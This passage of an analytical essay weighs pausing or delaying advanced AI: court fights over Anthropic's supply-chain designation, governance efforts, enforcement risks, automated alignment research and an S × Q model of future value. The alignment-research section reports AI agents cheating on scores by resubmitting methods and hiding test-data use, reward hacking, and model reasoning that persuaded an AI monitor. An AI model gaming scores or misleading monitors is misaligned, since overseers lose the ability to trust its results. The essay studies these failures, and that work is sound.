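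The government applied the label under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August a California judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It was enough for the judges that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory alter it through updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

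Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request. They argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour, and that no company could keep its safety promises if the Pentagon could penalise every safeguard it disliked. The appeals court's reasoning applies beyond Anthropic, because every developer trains its own models and can usually update them.

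There is also a democratic case for the Pentagon's position, since nobody elected Anthropic and a company with different values could use the same freedom to obstruct a good government. But a promise to stay within the law offers little protection where legislators have not yet decided what AI may do, as with many kinds of surveillance.

So far the government has punished Anthropic without getting what it wanted. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but it kept its limits and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A developer that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income would probably have given in.

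### An accord and a task force

The government's other measures in 2026 left the companies in charge. Six companies signed the White House accord in September: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They promised internal risk reviews, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that the companies wanted to give people confidence "that the technology works in the way that we intend".

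The accord is voluntary, though the White House has considered making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of independent board committees by the end of January. Their new controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That could help against AI that escapes control, but in a coup by a company's own leader, the AI would be doing what the leader intended.

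In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and one of its three vice chairs, Emil Michael, is a defence undersecretary. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build the system companies will use to report break-ins and other incidents to the government. The force held its first official meeting on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules, and has until mid-February to report. Its charter includes examining whether the law should require companies to report incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. These steps give the state more knowledge but very little new authority, and people who work in intelligence and defence will get that knowledge first.

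Informal pressure may matter more. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive days after he had resigned, and Trump said he had personally persuaded the board to do it. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* retells a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act, which lets the president direct private industry, as leverage. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a Pentagon official denied the conversations took place. Horowitz writes that Trump afterwards suggested a federal stake in Nvidia. Even if the Pentagon never discussed using the act, a president helped decide who runs the main supplier of AI chips.

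Some people on both the left and the right now want public ownership. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that society cannot leave a weapon like AI to oligarchs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for giving the government shares in private companies.

The public has had little influence so far. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want safety rules for AI even if they slow development, and only 2 per cent think AI is advancing too slowly. Yet no binding federal law sets such rules. That may change, since Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. The heavy defeat of the president's party is also evidence that American elections still work, provided the winners take their seats in January.

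With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to get past the filibuster and 11 to override a veto. An override would also take as many as 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks a strong AI law will struggle to win that many votes, though Congress could pass popular measures such as better security for models. Even a few months' delay would mean that a more independent Congress was in office before advanced AI arrived, and a delay past January 2029 would mean a different president.

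### Railways, reactors and the internet

Powerful technologies don't necessarily move into the hands of the state over time. The American military paid for the internet's forerunner from 1969, but in 1995 the government handed the main network over to private companies. By then it had become useful to millions of customers, and officials saw no need to keep it.

Nuclear energy in the United States also began under state control. The army ran the project that built the atomic bomb. Congress gave control to a civilian commission in 1946 and let companies own reactors under licence from 1954, but the government kept the weapons. It could do this because power stations and bombs use different equipment. Such a split would be harder with advanced AI, because the same model might be used both to run a factory and to plan a war.

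The state has also taken over private industry in emergencies. The American government ran the railways and the telephone network during the First World War, but returned both to their owners by 1920. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes a wartime project that the government kept. It had begun building a dam and explosives factories in Alabama, and in 1921 Henry Ford offered to take them over. Congress refused, and the site later became part of a public power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority.

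War and military usefulness explain these cases better than the passage of time does. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control, but most fail. A peaceful ten-year delay might leave AI under private control, whereas a crisis over Taiwan could bring it under military control within weeks, with or without a delay.

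### Would enforcement breed tyranny?

Some critics of a pause fear the governments that would enforce it more than the companies building AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thought in 2023 that governments would almost certainly fail to enforce a worldwide pause. She put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if they succeeded, because she thought success would probably require some kind of global government. She put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1 to 2 per cent, so on her figures a successful pause would be far more dangerous than the risk it was meant to prevent. On Alexander's figure of 20 per cent for AI destroying the world, a successful pause could be worthwhile even with a substantial risk of tyranny. Both sets of figures are personal estimates.

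In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Any country that ignored the restrictions could become immensely rich, and governments cannot agree to abolish tax havens, where the temptation is much smaller. Training also keeps getting cheaper. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for computer vision about every nine months.

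If a dangerous training run costs $1 billion today and these two trends continue, with hardware prices halving every 2.5 years, it will cost $1 billion × 2^−(t/2.5 + t/0.75) after t years.

| Length of delay | Cost if only hardware improves | Cost if algorithms improve too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $760 million | $300 million |
| 5 years | $250 million | $2.5 million |
| 10 years | $63 million | $6,000 |
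| 30 years | $240,000 | Less than one cent |

The last figure is absurd, and progress would certainly slow before then, especially if a pause stopped researchers from running large experiments. But the table shows why enforcement gets harder. During a one-year delay, inspectors would need to watch only a few large companies. After ten years they might have to watch universities and criminal gangs, and after thirty perhaps everyone with a computer, unless they had also stopped chips and algorithms from improving. Barnett points out that stopping algorithms from improving would mean policing what we ordinarily consider free speech. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

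Barnett also fears that the distrust and corruption of a police state would outlast the pause. He points out that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, decades after reunification. This shows that a regime can have a lasting effect on political opinion, but voting for a socialist in a free election is not the same as supporting dictatorship. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence for one was good enough.

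In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander calls it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". He argues that treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, as with the Kyoto agreement on climate change. In his view, plenty of people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but they would stop once the ban threatened their laptops or required their country to give up sovereignty. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, added that most treaties do some good without fully succeeding, and that none has yet led to global tyranny.

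Existing nuclear controls support Alexander and Manheim. Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and limiting their spread did not require a world government. Barnett's example of nuclear power also weakens his argument. He observes that American nuclear capacity has been nearly flat since 1990, partly because of strict regulation, but the United States did not become a police state to enforce that regulation.

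Nuclear controls are an imperfect guide, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their weapons, so it required less of the strongest countries than a ban on advanced AI would. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. Inspectors can find a uranium plant much more easily than an idea for a better algorithm, so AI development resembles the uranium case only while it needs huge data centres. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. This is most plausible during a short or medium delay.

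Alexander's reply persuasively answers the fear of world dictatorship, but a weak treaty could still leave advanced AI to whoever ignored it, as Bostrom also warns. A national government could also abuse its inspection powers at home long before anyone built a world state. To avoid both problems, he suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were close, they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centres were idle. This would require far fewer intrusive powers than a permanent ban.

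### Who can check whom

None of the possible controllers is reliably liberal, so it is safer to ask who could stop each of them from misusing advanced AI.

| Controller | Who can check it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Courts, regulators, staff and rival companies | AI replaces the staff, or one company gets far ahead |
| Elected government | Voters, legislature, courts and press | The legislature stops resisting, or secrecy hides the misuse |
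| Army or intelligence service | Civilian leaders and a few legislators with clearances | AI replaces the officers who might refuse an unlawful order |
| International body | Member governments and their inspectors | Members cheat, or one or two of them dominate it |

Private control does better on this test than its critics suggest as long as several companies compete and a government can enforce the law against all of them, but it does very badly once one company is far ahead. Under government control, voters can remove the government, but that takes years, and V-Dem's score for how well Congress restrains the president has fallen sharply. Military control is the most dangerous because so few outsiders may know what the systems can do. An international body would be hard for any one country to capture, but if it escaped its members' control, nobody outside it could intervene.

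Mixed arrangements keep more of these checks. Kim mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk, but not run the company. The company could still refuse unlawful government requests, and the government could stop the company's reckless plans. But this works only if courts protect a company that refuses, which is the issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

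Who controls AI after a delay therefore depends mainly on how the delay comes about. If a leading company voluntarily slows down for a year, much the same people will be in charge afterwards, with a new Congress watching them. If a government stops private development for ten years but exempts its own military, a few officials could end up controlling the country's only advanced AI, even if the public had become more liberal in the meantime.

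## What a delay could buy

A delay might change who controls advanced AI, but most people who support one want time for researchers to make AI safer, for people to think harder about what is valuable, and for governments to learn to oversee the technology. These gains would come at very different speeds. Some may require more capable AI than we have now, and some could disappear soon after development resumed.

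### Failures that researchers can measure

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, even when nobody is checking. Parts of this research can now be done very fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, inventing facts, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on three to five public tests, and tried again.

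A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model scored 60 out of 100 before training and 90 afterwards, the method had closed 75 per cent of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across the tests, which drops sharply if a method neglects any one of them. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have been 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

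Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the result, reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

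In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. AI may therefore be able to help align systems more capable than itself, at least on these tests.

A delay of a few months would allow a great deal of progress on failures of this kind with the AI we already have. It is less clear that the progress would last, because Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which developers would give these models when the delay ended.

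### Failures that nobody can measure yet

Chen and colleagues chose problems that have public tests. They contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising AI whose work people cannot check, or finding information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. An agent working on these harder problems has no reliable score to improve, and it may exploit an unreliable one. Even with clear rules and a monitor reading their code, the agents in the study cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of test data.

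The problems without tests could therefore determine how long a delay needs to be. Suppose making advanced AI safe would take ten years at the present pace, and automation makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times faster. The job then takes 10 × (1 − f + f/k) years. If AI does half of the work ten times faster, the job still takes 5.5 years, and it would take five even if AI did that half instantly. If AI does nine tenths of the work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 years. Nobody knows the real fraction. *We're not ready*, an essay from 2023, argued that even decades might not be enough, because nobody could predict when the necessary scientific breakthroughs would come. The new results justify more optimism about the measurable part of the work, but hardly any about the rest.

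Some problems are also getting harder. In a later assessment of misbehaviour by its own models, Anthropic reports that as models advance, it becomes more difficult to monitor them and to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the misbehaviour could be, and it found that a model's mistaken reasoning could persuade the AI monitor reading it. But the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on with a task has generally become rarer in newer models, and extra alignment training seems to reduce it.

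If some problems get harder as AI improves, a delay would give researchers more time and keep those problems from getting harder in the meantime. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up with models that improve ever faster. A delay would let alignment catch up even if safety research did not speed up, because the models would stop improving for a while.

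### Research on a frozen frontier

Researchers may also learn less from models that stop improving. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) predicts that alignment research would enter a "winter" during a pause. Engineers improve complicated systems by testing them, noticing faults and correcting them. Belrose thinks a pause would interrupt this process by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already align fairly well. She expects that plausible but false theories would then become orthodoxy, because no experiment could refute them. Her evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly did theory and argued about philosophy. She thinks little of this work helped and some of it misled people.

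One commenter replied that the failure of the early theorists does not show that current methods will succeed, since those theorists were unlikely to solve alignment if it is as hard as they believed. The commenter also questioned whether training a chatbot to behave well changes its goals, since the chatbot may only learn to play a nicer character. Belrose answered that having a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, which researchers can test. Critics of that answer worry about dangers that appear only in systems too powerful to test safely.

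The automated research of 2026 gives some support to both sides. The agents experimented mainly on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, so researchers could do a lot of this work while development of the most advanced models was paused. But the agents ran on a very capable model, and nobody would have had them if development had stopped at GPT-4. A delay that began now would leave researchers with these tools, so Belrose's objection is weaker than it was in 2023. It still applies to faults that only more advanced systems will have. Researchers might learn less about those faults in thirty years without new models than in a few years with slightly better ones.

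Belrose also argues that safety gains could be lost when a pause ends. Most proposals would restrict AI training but not research on chips, so computing power would keep getting cheaper. If developers could use all the extra power as soon as the pause ended, AI might improve so abruptly that the safety methods they had tested stopped working before anyone could correct them. Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the restrictions in stages or by limiting chips as well, though Belrose doubts that they would do either carefully. The problem is minor for a short delay but could become severe as the delay lengthens.

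### A month or a million years of reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and only then reflect at length on its values. MacAskill has suggested many centuries for this, and *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also attributes the figure of "a million years" to him. Thirty years would be far too short. An ordinary delay would also lack the safety this requires, since wars, pandemics and existing AI would still threaten people while they reflected.

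Extra time would help most if philosophers eventually agreed, but there is little sign that they do so within decades. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. In their 2020 survey, which drew on a wider group, 62 per cent did. Dai observes that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem can still reach very different conclusions. If they disagree mainly because they weigh the same arguments differently, another ten years of published arguments may not bring them much closer.

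A short delay could still improve the philosophy that goes into AI. Dai complains that alignment teams have almost no professional philosophers to consult, and could name only Amanda Askell as someone working closely with them. Companies could hire more within months, without waiting for better AI. Dai compares the shortage to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists, though he notes that physicists have a settled body of theory to teach the engineers, whereas ethics has none. New hires could therefore warn a company that it was treating a disputed question as settled, but they could not resolve the question for it.

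MacAskill also has a more general aim, which does not require philosophers to agree first. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Society can seek things that help with almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance and the ability to avoid war, while keeping many options open. MacAskill rejects designing a utopia because past visions of utopia now look dreadful. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because it gives no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser. The long reflection is one form that viatopia could take.

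Goldstein and Salib worry that both ideas sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a choice between two plans. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of reaching 50 per cent of the best possible value. In the second, society stays liberal and is certain to reach 45 per cent. The coup's expected value is only 10 per cent (0.2 × 50), but it is the only plan with any chance of reaching viatopia.

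The example shows that it would be a mistake to pursue the threshold regardless of the consequences. It is a weaker objection to MacAskill's wider proposal, because he wants to preserve options and let better arguments win, and a coup would work against both.

The objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. Goldstein and Salib worry that such a reflection would require a ban on growth. They also consider handing it to a superintelligence that could finish it in an hour. If people found the AI's conclusions repugnant, society could force them to obey, which would be illiberal, or the AI could argue its case in public like anyone else and perhaps persuade nobody. They add that if reflection only means free debate, liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries.

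An earlier suggestion by MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, answers part of this criticism. When AI begins to improve very rapidly, the leading country could pause frontier development for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later perhaps by several, with better AI to advise them each time. Nobody would have to commit to centuries without growth. MacAskill also imagines an international convention that has a month to write a constitution for the world after advanced AI. The convention could adopt a temporary constitution and meet again a year later.

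Commenting on MacAskill's proposal for short renewable pauses, Jacob Watts pointed out that a world sliding into lock-in could also have a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before. Another commenter thought that supporters of rapid AI progress would see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, and so oppose it. The leaders who decide whether to extend a pause might also benefit from extending it. The proposal makes a long reflection easier to begin, but liberal institutions would still have to decide when it should end.

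### Two years of rule-making

Work on governance can proceed without better AI, and the record of 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of what a year of it can produce. In August 2025 the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply. Among other things, they require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission had proposed the underlying law in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce these rules.

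American states have moved faster. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it took effect the following January. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. From January 2027 it will require similar safety plans and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further with a law on independent audits, which let outsiders check whether a company follows its safety plan.

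In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for discussing incidents. This could eventually matter more than any state law, because a long delay would probably need both countries to take part. But it took a summit between their presidents just to arrange the talks, and the agreement doesn't limit either country's AI. Agreeing on rules that let each country inspect the other's data centres would presumably take much longer.

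Other safeguards weakened over the same period. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

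Judging by this record, a quick state could pass a law and bring it into force within a one-year delay, but a body like the EU, starting from scratch, would need much longer. Over five to ten years, regulators could gain experience, courts could settle what the rules mean, and legislators could correct their mistakes. Laws are also more likely than company pledges to survive the end of a delay, because repealing a law requires a majority, while a company can withdraw a pledge overnight. But rules written for today's systems might fit advanced AI badly.

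All of this happened while AI was advancing at full speed, which is probably one reason legislators acted. During a quiet delay they might turn to other problems and create fewer safeguards in the next year than they did in the last two.

### Pause now or in two years

The best time for a pause depends on how much its benefits require better AI. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Dai asked why MacAskill, who is pessimistic about the quality of the future, wants a pause only after AI reaches human level, rather than the immediate one that Holly Elmore campaigns for. People could use a pause now to work out what good philosophical reasoning is, persuade companies to consider building AI that is uncertain about morality and wants to do good, and look for ways to make such AI safe. Dai argued that many chances to improve the future seem to arise during the transition to advanced AI, some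 of them early. Because few people are working on them yet, he thinks going ahead without a pause would lose them permanently.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studied AI-enabled coups, replied that a pause would be "significantly more beneficial (plausibly by 10x)" once AI could greatly help with these problems. If he had to choose, he would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He thinks pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He called his views very tentative, and he still supports efforts to make a pause possible, since the world may need one in two years and is very far from ready for it.

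Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early one could build the infrastructure and set a precedent for another. It could also give people time to make AI better at philosophy, and so more useful during the next pause. If people waited to pause, AI might speed up science and the manipulation of people much more than it sped up philosophy.

Davidson said he had been thinking of pauses as a limited supply to be used at the best moment. He accepted that a pause today might make a later one more likely, but feared it could make one less likely if people saw no concrete results. He also wondered whether it would be better to spread the same total delay over a general slowdown, so that researchers could deal with problems as they arose.

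Even if Davidson's factor of ten is right, whether to pause now depends on how doing so would affect the chance of a later pause. Suppose a pause now is worth 1, a pause in two years is worth 10, and pausing now changes the probability of the later pause by Δ. Pausing now is then worth 1 + 10Δ. Its value doubles if it makes the later pause 10 percentage points more likely, and it does more harm than good if it makes the later pause more than 10 points less likely. Dai and Davidson therefore disagree mostly about politics, particularly about whether the public would see an early pause as a success.

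The factor of ten is most plausible for alignment, because AI agents can already do some of the research and better ones could do more. For philosophy, its plausibility depends on whether AI learns to judge arguments well or only to produce them. It is least plausible for governance. Inspectors need training and legal powers before anyone can enforce a pause. If governments put off that preparation for two years, they may be unable to carry out the later pause that Davidson prefers. They could start preparing now without pausing AI development.

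## Weighing worse values against lower risk

A delay can make advanced AI safer but leave it in the hands of people with worse values. The S × Q model, from MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, lets us compare the two effects by multiplying the probability that humanity survives (S) by the quality of the future if it does (Q). Nobody has measured either quantity, so the inputs to the calculations here are illustrative unless a source is named.

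Besides counting catastrophe as zero, the model assumes that nearly all value lies in the distant future, so the years of delay hardly count. It also assumes that a delay does not change a civilisation's chance of getting through later centuries if it gets through this one.

### The break-even point

Suppose a delay changes S from S₀ to S₁ and Q from Q₀ to Q₁. The delay is worthwhile if S₁ × Q₁ is greater than S₀ × Q₀, or equivalently if Q₁/Q₀ is greater than S₀/S₁. If S rises from 0.80 to 0.85, S₀/S₁ is 0.941, so Q can fall by up to 5.9 per cent before the gain is lost. For small changes, a delay is worthwhile if S rises by a larger proportion than Q falls.

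The proportional loss in Q that someone should accept does not depend on how high Q is. It is the same for someone who expects the future to reach 5 per cent of its potential as for someone who expects 90 per cent. The starting risk matters a great deal, because even a delay that removed all of it could justify a proportional fall in Q no larger than the risk itself. If the risk is 1 to 2 per cent, Nora Belrose's figure, even a slight decline in values would be a reason not to wait.

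Q depends partly on values and partly on other things, such as whether wars break out after AI arrives. If half of Q depends on the values prevailing when AI arrives, those values would have to worsen by 11.8 per cent to lower Q by 5.9 per cent. If only a tenth of Q depends on them, they would have to worsen by 59 per cent. The relevant values are those of whoever controls AI, and no existing index measures them.

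### How long to wait

The best length of a delay depends on how quickly each extra year stops helping. Suppose that after a delay of T years

S(T) = 0.95 − 0.15e^(−T/5).

The probability of survival then starts at 80 per cent and rises towards 95 per cent, since no amount of research can remove the last 5 per cent of risk. About 63 per cent of the possible improvement comes in the first five years. Suppose also that Q falls at a constant yearly rate q, so that Q(T) = Q₀e^(−qT).

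To find the T that makes S × Q largest, take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and set its rate of change to zero. This gives the stopping rule

S′/S = −Q′/Q,

where S′ and Q′ are the yearly changes in S and Q. In words, keep waiting as long as another year would raise S by a larger proportion than it lowers Q. With the curves above, −Q′/Q is just q, and the best delay is

T = 5 × ln[(0.03 + 0.15q) / 0.95q].

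The table shows how much each length of delay would change the value of the future compared with no delay, for three rates of decline.

| Yearly fall in Q | Best delay | Change at best delay | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8 years | +2.2% | +1.4% | +1.2% | −4.9% | −35% |
| 0.5% | 9.3 years | +10.6% | +2.9% | +9.1% | +10.5% | +2.2% |
| 0.1% | 17.3 years | +16.1% | +3.3% | +11.3% | +15.1% | +15.2% |

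A one-year delay does some good in every row. It would do harm only if Q fell by more than about 3.3 per cent in that year. A thirty-year delay might be excellent or disastrous, depending on how fast Q falls, which nobody knows.

The results also depend on how fast research makes AI safer. If 63 per cent of the improvement came in one year instead of five, the best delay would shrink to 2.1 years at a 2 per cent decline in values, 3.5 years at 0.5 per cent and 5.1 years at 0.1 per cent, because there would soon be little safety left to gain. If it took twenty years, the best delay would lengthen to 11 years at 0.5 per cent and 42 years at 0.1 per cent. But at 2 per cent, any delay would make things worse, because from the first day values would worsen faster than safety improved. Slow research therefore justifies a long delay only if values are fairly stable.

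### If values improve or recover

If Q rises, both effects of waiting are good, so the stopping rule has no solution and, taken literally, implies that it is best to wait forever. The best delay is finite, though, because improvement presumably levels off and each year also brings some danger from sources other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, which we can add to the rule as a harm of waiting. Suppose Q starts by rising about 1 per cent a year and levels off at 20 per cent above its present value, as Q₀ × [1 + 0.2(1 − e^(−T/20))], while other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying everything. The best delay is then about 43 years.

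A constant rate of decline also describes politics poorly, because political declines often reverse. Suppose Q falls by 4 per cent a year for three years, then recovers completely over the next three and stays level. At the start, another year of delay raises S by only 3.75 per cent, less than the fall in Q, so the rule implies no delay. Yet a ten-year delay would leave Q where it began and raise the value of the future by 16 per cent. The rule finds only the nearest peak in that value, and a longer delay may reach a higher one. This matters for a country such as the United States, whose democracy has just declined sharply and may recover.

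### When survival and quality go together

So far S and Q have varied independently, but a world in great danger from AI is probably badly run in other ways too. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and Q is 19 per cent of the best feasible level. In the badly run state, the risk is 38 per cent and Q is 1 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average Q is 10 per cent. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was in the badly run state. The future they saved therefore has an expected Q of 1.9 per cent, rather than the average of 10 per cent.

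This greatly changes the break-even point. Suppose a delay removes a quarter of the risk in each state, so that average survival again rises from 80 to 85 per cent. Most of the extra survival happens in the state where the future is worth little, so the expected value rises by only about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent fall in Q in both states would cancel that gain, compared with the 5.9 per cent fall needed if S and Q were independent.

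The example is deliberately extreme, and the link could run the other way. We do not know how much the best possible algorithms could achieve with a given amount of computing. If they could achieve a great deal, AI will become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also do more with its computers. The most dangerous worlds would then be the ones most worth saving. MacAskill and Trammell consider this the weaker of the two arguments but call the matter debatable. I also think it is weaker, because incompetent government is a familiar cause of both accidents and bad outcomes, while the effect of better algorithms on the value of the future is a guess.

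### Futures that are not worth zero

A future controlled by AI systems might still have some value. Let *a* be that value as a fraction of Q. A delay that prevents a takeover then gains only the difference between Q and that value, so the break-even fall in Q becomes 5.9 × (1 − *a*) per cent. If an AI-controlled future would be half as good as a human one, the break-even fall is only 2.9 per cent. If it would be equally good, no loss of quality is worth accepting. If it would be better, as Barnett thinks possible, preventing it does harm in the long run.

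The future after human extinction may also have some value. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out, and they give roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no one from Earth did. A takeover by an AI system that spread worthless machinery through space could therefore be worse than a pandemic that killed everyone, because it would leave no room for these successors. This is a reason to treat the two risks separately and to care more about preventing the takeover.

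Some futures could be worse than nothing, for instance if a cruel regime kept vast numbers of people or digital minds in misery. The S × Q model counts these under Q, because somebody has survived. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best feasible one is good, and the other futures in which we survive are worth 0.12 on average. Q is then 0.98 × 0.12 − 0.02, or 0.098. If a delay raised the chance of the terrible future from 2 to 3 per cent, Q would fall to 0.086, a loss of more than 11 per cent and about twice what a rise in S from 0.80 to 0.85 could offset.

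A small chance of a terrible regime can therefore matter more than a broad decline in tolerance, and it could matter more still if suffering carries more moral weight than comparable happiness. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering four to ten times the weight, though he expects missed opportunities for good to be much more common than deliberate harm. But hurrying could also lead to a terrible regime. The model also requires Q to be positive overall. If Q is negative, a lower S is better and the calculation reverses.

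### A narrow target

How much a change in values affects Q depends on how many kinds of future are nearly as good as possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very few are. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people living freely and at peace, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Even this could miss most of the value that was possible. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that stayed in one solar system might achieve a billionth of the value it could have. If digital minds can be harmed, a free society that owned them as property might do enormous wrong without its citizens noticing. But giving digital minds the vote could quickly end human influence, which on some views would also be a disaster.

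They suggest that the value of a future works like a product of several factors, so one very low factor can ruin it, much as chronic pain can ruin an otherwise good life. In their simplest model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth 0.48.

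In such a model, if a delay made each of the five factors 1.2 per cent worse, Q would fall by 5.9 per cent, the largest fall that a five-point gain in survival can justify. But improvements multiply in the same way, so a narrow target makes small changes matter more without settling whether to hurry. It also isn't obvious that liberal values matter most. The mistakes that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe could all happen in a liberal society. A liberal society's main advantage may be that people are free to point out such mistakes. If so, losing free inquiry would damage several factors at once, while losing some other liberal custom might damage none.

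Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, so one future is twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as the certainty of the second. On this measure, if the target is narrow, we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people will reject this conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it is not intuitively obvious, but they reply that it is hard to construct a plausible moral view without some such result. If value grows in proportion to resources, for example, a near-best future has to use almost all the resources within reach for one very specific purpose.

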